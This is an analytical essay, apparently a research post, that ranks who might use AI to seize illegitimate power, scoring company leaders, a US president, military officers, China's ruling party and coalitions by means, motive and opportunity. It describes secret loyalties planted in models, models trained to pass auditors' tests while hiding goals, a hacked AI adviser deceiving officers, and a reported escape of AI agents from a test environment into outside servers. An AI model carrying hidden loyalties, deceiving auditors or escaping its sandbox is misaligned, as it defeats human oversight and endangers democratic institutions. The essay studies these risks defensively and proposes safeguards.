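| Ranking by chance of taking power | The chain of probabilities |
| Ranking by expected harm | The chain, multiplied by the harm if the actor succeeds |
| A quick ranking from coarse scores | The product, with close totals treated as ties |
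| Choosing precautions | The three scores side by side |

A minimum for means helps shorten the list because an actor with almost no means can't succeed, however much it wants to. The analyst should drop an actor only if it would fall short even on a generous estimate, and should reconsider a dropped actor if it finds a powerful ally. A minimum for motive would be a mistake because it would remove people like A on the weakest evidence, and their office may soon pass to someone else.

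An early-warning service needs to watch ambitious people even if they are unlikely to succeed, because failed attempts can also kill people. A legislature that wants to prevent successful takeovers can start with whichever factor is easiest to reduce, because halving any one of them halves the result.

The plain average of the three factors is useful only for identifying actors who seem safe because of a single low score. A ranks first by average but last by product, because its low motive score reduces the product much more than the average. When the two rankings differ this much, the first precaution should be a second barrier, such as divided command over military AI, that would still work if the judgement about motive were wrong.

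Whichever rule the analyst uses, they should test how much the ranking depends on uncertain scores. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a combined measure of power over AI. It follows a handbook on such indices that makes sensitivity analysis a separate step after weighting and combining. Krisper recommends replacing single scores with ranges and running many simulations.

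Suppose A's motive score could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4, with every value equally likely, and all the other scores are right. When the three actors are ranked by product, A comes first about 67% of the time, second about 6% and last about 26%. A's average product over the range is 0.171, compared with B's 0.125, so the best single estimate puts A first, although the original motive score of 0.1 put A last.

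## Applying the tests to leaders of AI companies

The most obvious candidates are the people who run the leading American AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. The outcome used to score them is illegitimate control of the US government within the next ten years.

### A chief executive who becomes dictator

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures published in October 2025, a fictional chief executive wants cures and prosperity for everyone but also likes being in control. He expects the government to panic once it realises how powerful AI has become, and perhaps to nationalise his company. So he plants secret loyalties in the next model before deciding how to use them.

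The government takes over supervision of the company, but the models already serve the company's leader. They help persuade officials to close rival American projects and give him those projects' computing power. Without needing a coup, he ends up ruling as adviser to a president with no real power, much as a shogun governed Japan in the emperor's name.

The scenario rests on four assumptions:

1. Alignment works, so developers can give an AI the goals they intend.
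2. Checking an AI's goals is harder, so nobody discovers the plot.
3. One company and one country have a commanding lead.
4. The chief executive wants power and takes it when he can.

AI Futures admits that the first two are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, its makers can hardly know that they gave it the right ones. Davidson's interview with Filan suggests that insiders could resolve this because they may have much better tests than outside auditors. They could train a model to pass the auditors' tests and still check it with their own.

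Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself does not take over. Davidson puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10%, and multiplying the team's figures by the remaining 90% would give an overall range of 1.8% to 18%. With a 50% chance of AI takeover, the range would be 1% to 10%. The team's figures are not conditional on the four assumptions, so they already allow for the possibility that no chief executive wants to be a dictator. They cover one person acting alone, and the team thinks the chance is higher if small groups are included.

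The political half of the story is less convincing than the technical half. Slightly biased news feeds and better speeches might move many people a little, but the losers would probably notice if one unelected man kept winning. If he started with a one-in-a-thousand chance and manipulation multiplied his odds by ten, he would still have about a 1% chance. The best reply is that he starts out rich and famous, and that his AI is far better at politics than any human and also advises nearly everyone else.

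He also could not be sure whom the AI served. AI Futures points out that an AI loyal to him would look the same from outside as one that was using him and would later turn on him. Filan made a similar objection to Davidson, saying that a 5% chance of handing power to a machine is a big risk for people who already have comfortable lives. Davidson replied that a company that releases a powerful model has already accepted some risk of this kind, and that training the model to be loyal to one person need not add much. But he agreed that a plotter would want to get his AI into the army faster than his rivals got theirs in, and that a leader worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that.

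In an invented example, a chief executive thinks a loyal AI would give him an 80% chance of success, and he will act only if his overall chance is above 75%. A 5% risk that the AI is not loyal lowers his chance to 76% (0.95 × 0.8), so he still acts, but a 10% risk lowers it to 72%, so he does not. Doubt about the AI's loyalty therefore deters only people who were already close to their threshold, unless they think an AI takeover would be much worse than prison. That belief would raise their threshold.

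### Who can remove the leader

A leader's own votes count as means because he can use them to replace directors who oppose him. He has an opportunity if the board has the right to dismiss him but cannot make the dismissal last.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

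A nonprofit foundation has appointed OpenAI's directors since a reorganisation in October 2025. The directors can still dismiss the chief executive. Public shareholders have no say yet because the company has postponed its share offering, probably until 2027, according to Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a more complicated arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the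 offering was for 980 million ordinary shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all.

No founder can use the special share alone, because a majority of the founders must agree how to vote it. With all seven still members of their joint company, Dario Amodei needs at least three of the others. Without a majority, the share follows the votes of the ordinary shares, and it lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

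The trust is harder to assess. Before the offering, it could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its four seats was vacant in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive broke ties. The trust's three directors therefore could not have outvoted the other three, who included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The trust agreement is not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

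Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. People with that background may be good at recognising a power grab, but they would depend on technical staff to find a secret loyalty. The filing also denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

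Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are much harder to remove because each has long held a majority of his company's votes through shares that carry extra votes. Alphabet's chief executive can replace the head of Google DeepMind. Above the laboratory, nobody can easily remove Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held about half of Alphabet's votes between them.

| Company | Who can dismiss the leader | Main obstacle |
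|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, which a nonprofit foundation appoints | Staff and investors reversed the last dismissal |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which a trust chooses | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | None, unless Alphabet's leaders are part of the plan |
| Meta | The board, in theory | Zuckerberg can outvote the other shareholders |
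| SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX's board, in theory | Musk can outvote the other shareholders |

Dismissing a leader works only if it happens in time. In AI Futures' scenario, the chief executive loses his special access when the government steps in, but the models are already loyal to him, so losing it does not stop him.

### Staff who can refuse or talk

Even a leader whom nobody can dismiss needs people to carry out his orders. Davidson told Filan that asking all of a company's staff to keep quiet about a coup would backfire, because they are part of the wider society and talk about remarkable things. Staff also move between companies, which spreads knowledge and makes it harder for one company to get far ahead.

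AI company employees have shown that they can organise. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that many staff will speak publicly on a subject that affects their employers' profits, but weaker evidence that they can stop an employer, since it asked the government to act. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

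Speaking up can also be risky. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also reports the researchers' account, which differs from the company's. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni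 had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

An outsider cannot tell which account is right. An AI company has good reason to punish careless handling of its secrets, but a company that wanted to silence critics would give the same reason. The effect on the remaining staff matters more for a ranking than who was right. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

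Suppose, using invented figures, that a plot needs 30 employees and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of refusing or reporting to 2%, the chance that nobody did would rise to 55%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only three people, that chance would be 86% even with the original 5%. Replacing employees with AI can therefore weaken the check they provide more than intimidating them does.

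In AI Futures' scenario, AI already does most of the company's research, so the chief executive never has to ask an engineer for the technical work. Real companies are moving in that direction for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's main business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that automated its research this way could keep thousands of salespeople and lawyers and still have very few people who would see an improper change to a model.

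Staff sometimes support the leader. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring back a dismissed chief executive by threatening to resign. If AI did their work, such a threat would carry less weight, and a board might find it easier to dismiss a popular leader. But the board would also hear fewer warnings from staff about a dangerous leader.

Formal rights for employees could preserve some of the check. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Hall asks whether any engineer should be able to halt a release, leaving management to prove that the release is safe. He also suggests that a staff petition could trigger the 90-day delay he proposes. He cites the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX, where managers ignored or overruled employees who had seen problems. Such rights would need to cover changes to internal models as well as public releases, because a model with a secret loyalty could do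 harm before any release.

### Why companies might rank low

A sceptic would put all five leaders near the bottom of the list. None of them has police, soldiers or much legitimacy, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a government can threaten a company's business. Investors have noticed this danger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) picks out the president as one of the main themes of Anthropic's filing. It also reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, so other companies own much of what Anthropic needs to run its models.

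Rivals are another barrier. The company in AI Futures' scenario keeps a three-to-six-month lead over its American competitors, whereas Google's best public model tied with Anthropic's in October. Davidson argues that even two independent companies would reduce the risk a good deal. Each could test the other's AI for secret loyalties, and the army could let one company's system control a robot and the other's shut it down.

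An executive also has a harder technical task than a president, because the executive has to hide the AI's loyalty, while a president can put loyal AI into the army openly. Davidson notes that the armed forces take security seriously and worry about Chinese attempts to seize control of their systems. A search for foreign tampering might also find an executive's tampering.

These arguments are strong when applied to a sudden seizure by one company this year, but weaker over ten years. If a government merged the leading projects to compete with China, it would remove the company's rivals, and a company's private lead may already be longer than its public one. Companies also have exclusive access to their best models by default, while a president would have to intervene in their work to get exclusive access. AI Futures thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from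 making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. But the government would need to see inside the companies early, and have tamper-proof oversight of all their employees before AI can hide its goals.

### A range for each factor

Leaders of AI companies should score from 0.4 to 0.7 on means. A laboratory head whose employer can replace him and whose rivals have equally good AI belongs near 0.4. A score near 0.7 is for a leader who controls his company's votes, decides what its next model learns and supplies AI to much of the government. None scores 0.8, because an executive still has to gain control of armed force.

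The evidence on motive is thin. Davidson thinks chief executives will probably use AI to increase their influence a little. He cites Musk, who he says has altered the chatbot Grok's instructions to promote political views Musk likes. Davidson is less sure that any of them would go to extremes. Anthropic's filing describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story. That resembles the first premise of the benevolent ruler's argument, but founders often talk this way about their own companies.

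Each Anthropic founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. This is a large financial sacrifice but gives up no control. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the special share. The emails from Musk's lawsuit are about control of a company rather than a state. A range of 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable for ordinary times, and 0.5 to 0.7 when a leader believes a worse rival is about to win.

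Opportunity should score between 0.3 and 0.6. Close rivals and a government that punishes companies quickly support a score near 0.3, while secret internal models, weak boards and shrinking technical staffs support one near 0.6. Rushed military adoption of AI could raise the score further.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Means | 0.4–0.7 |
| Motive in ordinary times | 0.3–0.6 |
| Motive when a worse rival seems close | 0.5–0.7 |
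| Opportunity | 0.3–0.6 |

These ranges describe the job, so an analyst would need evidence about a particular person to narrow them. In ordinary times, the product of the three factors could range from 0.036 to 0.252, a sevenfold difference. Three middle scores give a product of 0.125, well inside that range.

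## Applying the tests to governments, armed forces, ruling parties and small coalitions

A company leader who wanted illegitimate control of the US government would have strong AI but no soldiers, while presidents, generals and ruling parties have soldiers but depend on other people for AI, chips or obedience.

### Elected heads of government

The United States is the most important case because most of the leading AI companies are American and the president commands the armed forces. Prime ministers in parliamentary systems usually rank lower, since parliament can remove them in a single vote and their governments probably rent their AI from abroad.

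An order by President Trump makes "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance" US policy, with the stated goals of promoting human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth quoted the order in the AI strategy that the Pentagon issued in January (Department of War, 2026). Seeking to dominate a technology is different from seeking to dominate other countries, and it is not evidence that a president wants to overthrow the constitution.

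The Insurrection Act gives a president broad power to use troops at home. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2022) calls the Act vague but "not a blank check", and *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai, 2026) finds substantial limits in its drafting history. According to *Trump Can't Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections* (Morales-Doyle, 2026), a president also has no legal authority to seize voting machines, send troops to polling stations or declare martial law. But these limits protect a country only if someone enforces them in time. Human soldiers may hesitate over a doubtful order while lawyers argue about it, whereas an automated force that puts the commander's orders first could act before a judge had considered the case.

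A president depends on private companies for AI. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which ties it to the few companies that make them. He also gave officials until July to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every new contract for AI services, which makes it harder for those companies to refuse a particular task. If one company refuses anyway, the Pentagon can replace it, as it did with Anthropic.

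A president would find it harder to get the best models for himself alone. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes an administration that chose not to regulate AI. In March the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and in June Trump signed an order asking companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. A president who demanded exclusive access would have to reverse this policy, which the companies would notice.

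The main dispute about American presidents is how well Congress and the courts can still restrain them. V-Dem, a research institute that asks several experts to score each aspect of a country's politics, lowered its Liberal Democracy score for the United States from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plausible range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall is much larger than the uncertainty. Only 36 of the dataset's 25,464 yearly scores, which go back to 1789, followed a steeper one-year drop. The Pew Research Center (2026) notes that V-Dem's measures of legislative and judicial constraints on the president are at their lowest in more than a century.

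Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) is slightly more hopeful. In July, 568 political scientists rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 on average, up from 53 in April 2025. Of them, 55% thought the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41% thought it had unfair elections with weak checks. Both projects rely on the judgement of scholars, who may share blind spots, so agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than it looks.

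The midterm elections then provided a test that does not depend on experts. On 3 November the Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). The president's party lost both chambers, which is good evidence that elections still work. The new majority can investigate the executive and refuse it money. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges it to start limiting emergency powers as well. However, Trump can veto a law that limits them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

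Courts and legislatures may also fall behind because, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, they have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI. He worries about a government whose AI officials would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when told to pursue its opponents. A committee that reads documents by hand could not keep up with such officials.

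For control of the US government, a president still scores 0.5 for means. He scores 0.8 for opportunity because he could use both the war with Iran that began in February and the hurried adoption of military AI that Hegseth ordered in January, which have separate causes. Anyone who expects the new Congress to be a strong check could reasonably score opportunity at 0.5 instead.

The motive score of 0.5 covers the office over ten years, in which at least two people will hold it. Bright Line Watch's experts expect American democracy to rate 49 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if another Republican wins and 72 if a Democrat does. An analyst scoring Trump himself would have to consider his attempt to overturn his 2020 defeat. He says he was correcting a stolen election, but the courts rejected his claims, and the episode could support a score above 0.5.

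A president would need fewer people to break the law for him if he tried to dominate several other states. Officers who would refuse to arrest members of Congress might obey an order to attack a foreign army. His means score therefore rises to 0.8, but his opportunity score falls to 0.5 because other countries have armies and some have nuclear weapons.

### Armed forces and security services

Senior officers control force more directly than anyone else, so means are their strongest factor, while motive is their weakest, at least in the United States. Davidson and colleagues explain that military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. American commanders also hand over command of large forces on schedule at the end of every posting. They therefore get 0.2 for motive, though officers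 in a country with a recent coup should score higher.

Generals who habitually obey civilian leaders stay out of politics, but the same habit can also help a president who gives an illegal order. The country is protected when its armed forces obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Military AI does neither unless someone designs it to. According to Davidson and colleagues, current military systems follow instructions and rely on human operators to keep within the law. This works only while there are human operators.

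Hegseth's strategy aims to make American forces "more lethal and efficient" and to keep them ahead of rivals that are also adopting AI. One of its projects would use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His argument is reasonable, because an army that adopts a decisive weapon too late may lose a war. But he also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. If a test for hidden loyalties exists only in Pentagon policy, the board can waive it. Congress could prevent this by putting the test into law.

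Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal, but Barak thinks relying on an AI's character to prevent a power grab is bound to fail. A soldier can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, whereas an AI inside a classified facility may have no information beyond its task. Commanders also need weapons that behave predictably, so Barak expects strong pressure to use models that rarely refuse. He would rather give courts, legislators and the press strong AI of their own to watch the government.

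Refusal and outside monitoring can work together. An AI can probably recognise an order to fire on a parliament without knowing much about politics, but it may not recognise one small step in a long plan. Refusal works best for the first kind of order, and outside monitoring for the second. Davidson and colleagues also propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, orders could pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones.

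Whether automation helps generals or presidents depends on how orders reach the machines. If machines take orders directly from the president, the officers in between lose the power to refuse those orders or overthrow the president. If orders still pass through the hierarchy, a general who commands machines no longer has to persuade troops to follow him. Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that putting commercial models such as Grok on military networks also changes who has authority over decisions. An assessor should therefore find out who can change a system's instructions as well as who is in the formal chain of command.

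Security services have less firepower than armies but more skill at breaking into computers. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most military staff rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They then occupy the main government buildings. They need no loyal robots and meet no serious resistance, because thousands of people stand aside on the advice of a system they trust. Using several independent advisers would make this much harder.

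Even a successful junta would need civilians, because Congress funds the armed forces and officers have no legal power to tax, legislate or run elections. American officers therefore get 0.5 for means. They also get 0.5 for opportunity, because nobody has recently tested how well civilians could stop them. Officers get the same scores for dominating other states, because they would need money and equipment from a government that might dismiss them.

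### Autocratic ruling parties

China's Communist Party already governs a state and commands its army, so it does not need to seize power at home, but AI could make its rule much harder to challenge. The party is strongest in its means inside China and weakest in its ability to overcome resistance abroad.

Amodei describes China as a high-tech surveillance state that has already used AI in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people in the country's west. He fears that more powerful systems could read nearly all communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government and detect disloyalty before it spreads. A censor or policeman may now quietly decline to pursue someone, a small protection that AI would remove.

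The party also has strong control over companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. Since 2023 China has required AI services for the public to produce content that reflects "core socialist values", so the party already has some say over how models behave. Its leaders may still be unable to order a secret change to a particular training run, because they would need willing engineers.

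The party's main shortage is chips. Amodei thinks China is several years behind the United States in making the most advanced ones in quantity. He runs an American competitor of Chinese AI companies and wants to ban chip sales to China, so he has an interest in this argument, though he could believe it anyway. The best Chinese public models are only about three months behind American ones, which suggests that the shortage has not stopped China from building strong models. It probably has more effect on how many copies China can run. Barak notes that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it could expand quickly if it had enough chips.

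The shortage matters less for tightening control at home than for dominating other countries. A police ministry can watch dissidents with last year's model, because the dissidents have nothing better. To dominate a country that has American AI and American weapons, China would need systems at least as good and enough chips to run them on a large scale. The party would probably rank first in a list based on ability to entrench a regime that already rules, but it should rank near the bottom of one based on ability to seize the US government.

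The main dispute is about what the party wants abroad. Amodei fears that a country with a large lead in AI could combine repression at home with power over everyone else and create a global dictatorship. The party says China opposes hegemony. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should benefit people everywhere, and opposed using it to interfere in other countries' affairs. It also objected to exclusive groups that stop other countries from developing the technology, and sees American limits on chip sales as an example of this. At home, the party presents its controls as necessary for stability and security.

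Public promises of this kind are weak evidence of intent, whether they come from Beijing or Washington. Each government also sees the other's pursuit of a lead as a threat, so some hostile conduct may come from fear. The party gets 0.5 for motive. For seizing the US government, it gets 0.2 for both means and opportunity, because it has no legal authority or troops there and American export controls have already stopped it from buying chips it badly wanted. For dominating several states, it gets 0.5 for both, because some autocrats welcome its surveillance technology but stronger countries would resist.

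A single score for the whole party can hide the danger that its leader could take power from the rest of it. The party has about 100 million members, and its leader needs many of them to govern. If AI did their work, he could ignore or purge people whose support he now needs. The party as an organisation would then lose power, even though it would still exist in name.

### Small coalitions across company and state

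If a president and the head of an AI company worked together, the company head could supply models with a hidden loyalty and the president could order the army to adopt them. The president could also protect the company from investigation and give it its competitors' computing power. Means are therefore the coalition's strongest factor, with a score of 0.8 for either outcome.

Lower-ranking officials could also form a coalition. A procurement officer, two engineers and the head of a cyber unit might together be able to install and activate a compromised system. Outsiders would find such a group harder to spot than an alliance of two famous people, but it would have little legal authority once it had acted.

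The coalition's weakest factor is motive, because every essential member has to be willing. If a president and an executive each have an independent 30% chance of being willing, the chance that both are willing is only 9%. Each must also risk revealing the idea to someone who may refuse and report it. An executive may well refuse, as Anthropic did over its two restrictions, although OpenAI was more cooperative. Neither company was considering a coup. On the three-level scale, motive should score 0.2 rather than 0.5 when two people must share it.

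Every recruit also creates another chance of a leak. Suppose, using invented figures, that each new member has a 10% chance of exposing the plot. Recruiting someone then multiplies the chance of success by 0.9, so it is worthwhile only if that person's help raises the chance by more than a ninth. An executive who raised a president's chance from 30% to 60% would be worth the risk, since 0.9 × 60% is 54%. A sixth general who raised it from 60% to 63% would not, since 0.9 × 63% is about 57%. Plotters who reason this way will recruit only a few people with rare abilities.

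More members also mean more possible rivals. Two people have one relationship that can fail, while six people have fifteen. AI makes these relationships worse. Davidson and colleagues expect that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with loyal machines, so a general who joins may be helping to build the force that makes him unnecessary. The executive can protect himself by making the models secretly loyal to him, but the president will expect this and may plan to arrest him first. A coalition could reduce the distrust by requiring two members to approve every important command, though each could then block the plot.

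It is unclear whether such a coalition is more dangerous than its most powerful member acting alone. A partner adds abilities immediately but might also object to the plan or leak it. As AI takes over more of the work, one person can do without partners. Coalitions are therefore most worth watching while AI companies have capabilities that the state needs but cannot yet command. A coalition that includes the president has the same opportunities he does, so it scores 0.8 for opportunity at home and 0.5 abroad.

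### Five actors and two outcomes

The scores below demonstrate the method and are not findings about any real person. They cover a ten-year period and use the motive scores for ordinary times. Company leaders keep middle scores on all three tests for seizing the US government. For dominating several states, their opportunity score falls to 0.2 because they would face foreign governments as well as their own. The president's row covers only plots without a company leader, so that plots involving both are counted once, in the coalition's row.

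Each set of three scores gives means, motive and opportunity, in that order.

| Actor | Seizing the US government | Average | Product | Dominating several states | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leader | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| US president | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
| Senior US officers | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
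| China's ruling party | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| President and company leader together | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.128 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.080 |

For seizing the US government, the average puts the president and the coalition joint first, followed by the company leader, the officers and the party. The product puts the president first. The coalition (0.128) and the company leader (0.125) are close behind him, and their scores are similar enough that they should count as tied for second.

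The president ranks first for dominating several states, on both the average and the product of the scores. The party and the coalition tie for second on the average, but the party ranks higher on the product. The company leader and the officers tie for last.

Moving one score by one step, such as from 0.5 to 0.8, shows how fragile these rankings are. Of the 23 possible changes for the first outcome, 19 leave the president first or joint first by either rule. He loses the top place if any of his own scores falls or if the coalition's motive rises to 0.5. That rise in motive would raise the coalition's product to 0.320, above his 0.200, so the order at the top depends heavily on whether two powerful people would trust each other.

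The lower places in the ranking are more stable. No single change puts the officers or the party above the president, the coalition or the company leader, though some changes produce ties. The party is always last or tied for last.

For dominating several states, the president stays first or joint first by average after all 25 possible changes, and by product after 23 of them. He never falls below joint second. Nobody else's rank is secure. For instance, if the company leader's opportunity rose from 0.2 to 0.5, that leader would move from joint last to joint second by product.

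The president's high rank depends on the choice of country as well as on the scores. A table for a small democracy with no leading AI company might put its own generals or a foreign government first.

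## How published rankings weigh the factors

The scores above rank a US president ahead of China's Communist Party for dominating several states. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts them in the opposite order, in an unusually explicit ranking of who might use AI to seize power. Other works name many of the same actors but don't rank them, or rank them for a different outcome.

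### Amodei's four tiers

Amodei lists the actors that worry him "in order of severity":

1. China's Communist Party
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

The ranking covers both harsher repression at home and domination of other countries. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first because he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China, and because he considers China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Democracies come second because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards against turning its army and intelligence services against its own citizens. Governments in the third tier don't develop leading models, but they could seize data centres on their territory and run such models there. Companies have the models, the expertise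 and daily contact with users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious.

His stated criteria are having the most access to AI, having the most political power, or having a history of repression. The "or" implies that one strong factor should be enough to put an actor near the top, but in practice he ranks actors more as if he were multiplying the three factors. AI companies come last even though they have at least as much access to AI as any government. North Korea is extremely repressive, but he treats it as a lesser danger because it has no significant AI industry. He singles out China as the country that most combines AI ability, autocracy and a surveillance state.

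Past repression is the only measure of motive. It is useful because it relies on conduct rather than speeches, but a clean record means little for an AI company, which has no police force to carry out repression. The measure also describes governments rather than their leaders, so it would miss a change of leader in a country with a good record.

Opportunity is not among the criteria, although Amodei relies on it when he discusses democratic safeguards and the laws that restrain companies.

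Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies in the last tier, and he admits that ranking them is awkward. His conflict of interest is a reason to check his argument rather than reject it. His claims about legitimacy and infrastructure are easy to check and correct for today's companies. The larger gap is that he doesn't discuss whether company leaders want power. He suggests that companies could promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. Those promises would restrain an ambitious chief executive if someone outside the company could enforce them.

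### Lists without an order

Davidson and colleagues name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They choose these groups because their positions give them control over AI or armed force, and do not compare their motives. They rank the risks only for secret loyalties, where they consider project leaders a greater risk than government officials or foreign adversaries. An unordered list suits their purpose because they recommend precautions against all three groups, but it is less useful to a legislature that has time to pass only one bill.

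Lists also vary with the route to power. For seizing power with an automated army, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names a country's enemies, people at the companies that build the army, and politicians already in office. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) sorts potential coup plotters only by access: the AI system itself, people with privileged access to it, and people with rogue access. This draws attention to thieves and hackers, whom a list of famous leaders would leave out, but it barely covers a president who has no access but can order someone else to use theirs.

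*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats companies and states as two routes to much the same result, in which a few organisations have control and individuals have less say over their lives. For someone worried about that result, it may not matter much which of the two comes first.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts the most weight on means, arguing that whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority. If that is right, troops and legal powers would matter only for getting control of the AI, and the companies that train the models would belong near the top of the ranking. Amodei also expects extremely powerful AI but ranks companies low, which makes sense only if governments can restrain them before their systems become that powerful.

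A scheme from 2023 comes closer to the three tests, though it doesn't rank anyone. It covers what an actor wants, how willing the actor is to use extreme methods to get it, and what resources the actor has. It leaves out opportunity, but it improves on a single score for motive. A religious leader might want one set of values to last forever but refuse to hurt anyone for it, while a politician might want only to win the next election but be ready to do almost anything. These two could get the same motive score, although only the politician is likely to try something soon. Resources can change faster than the other two factors, since a small group could steal a powerful model overnight.

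### Rankings for other outcomes

*AI Integrity* ranks nation-states first among those who might tamper with AI systems. It rates company insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, though terrorists would succeed less often than states. Among insiders, it singles out executives, who can often override security controls. Foreign states rank high partly because they can sabotage a system without having to govern anyone afterwards. The report also advises the US government on protecting its own systems, so it treats that government mainly as a potential victim.

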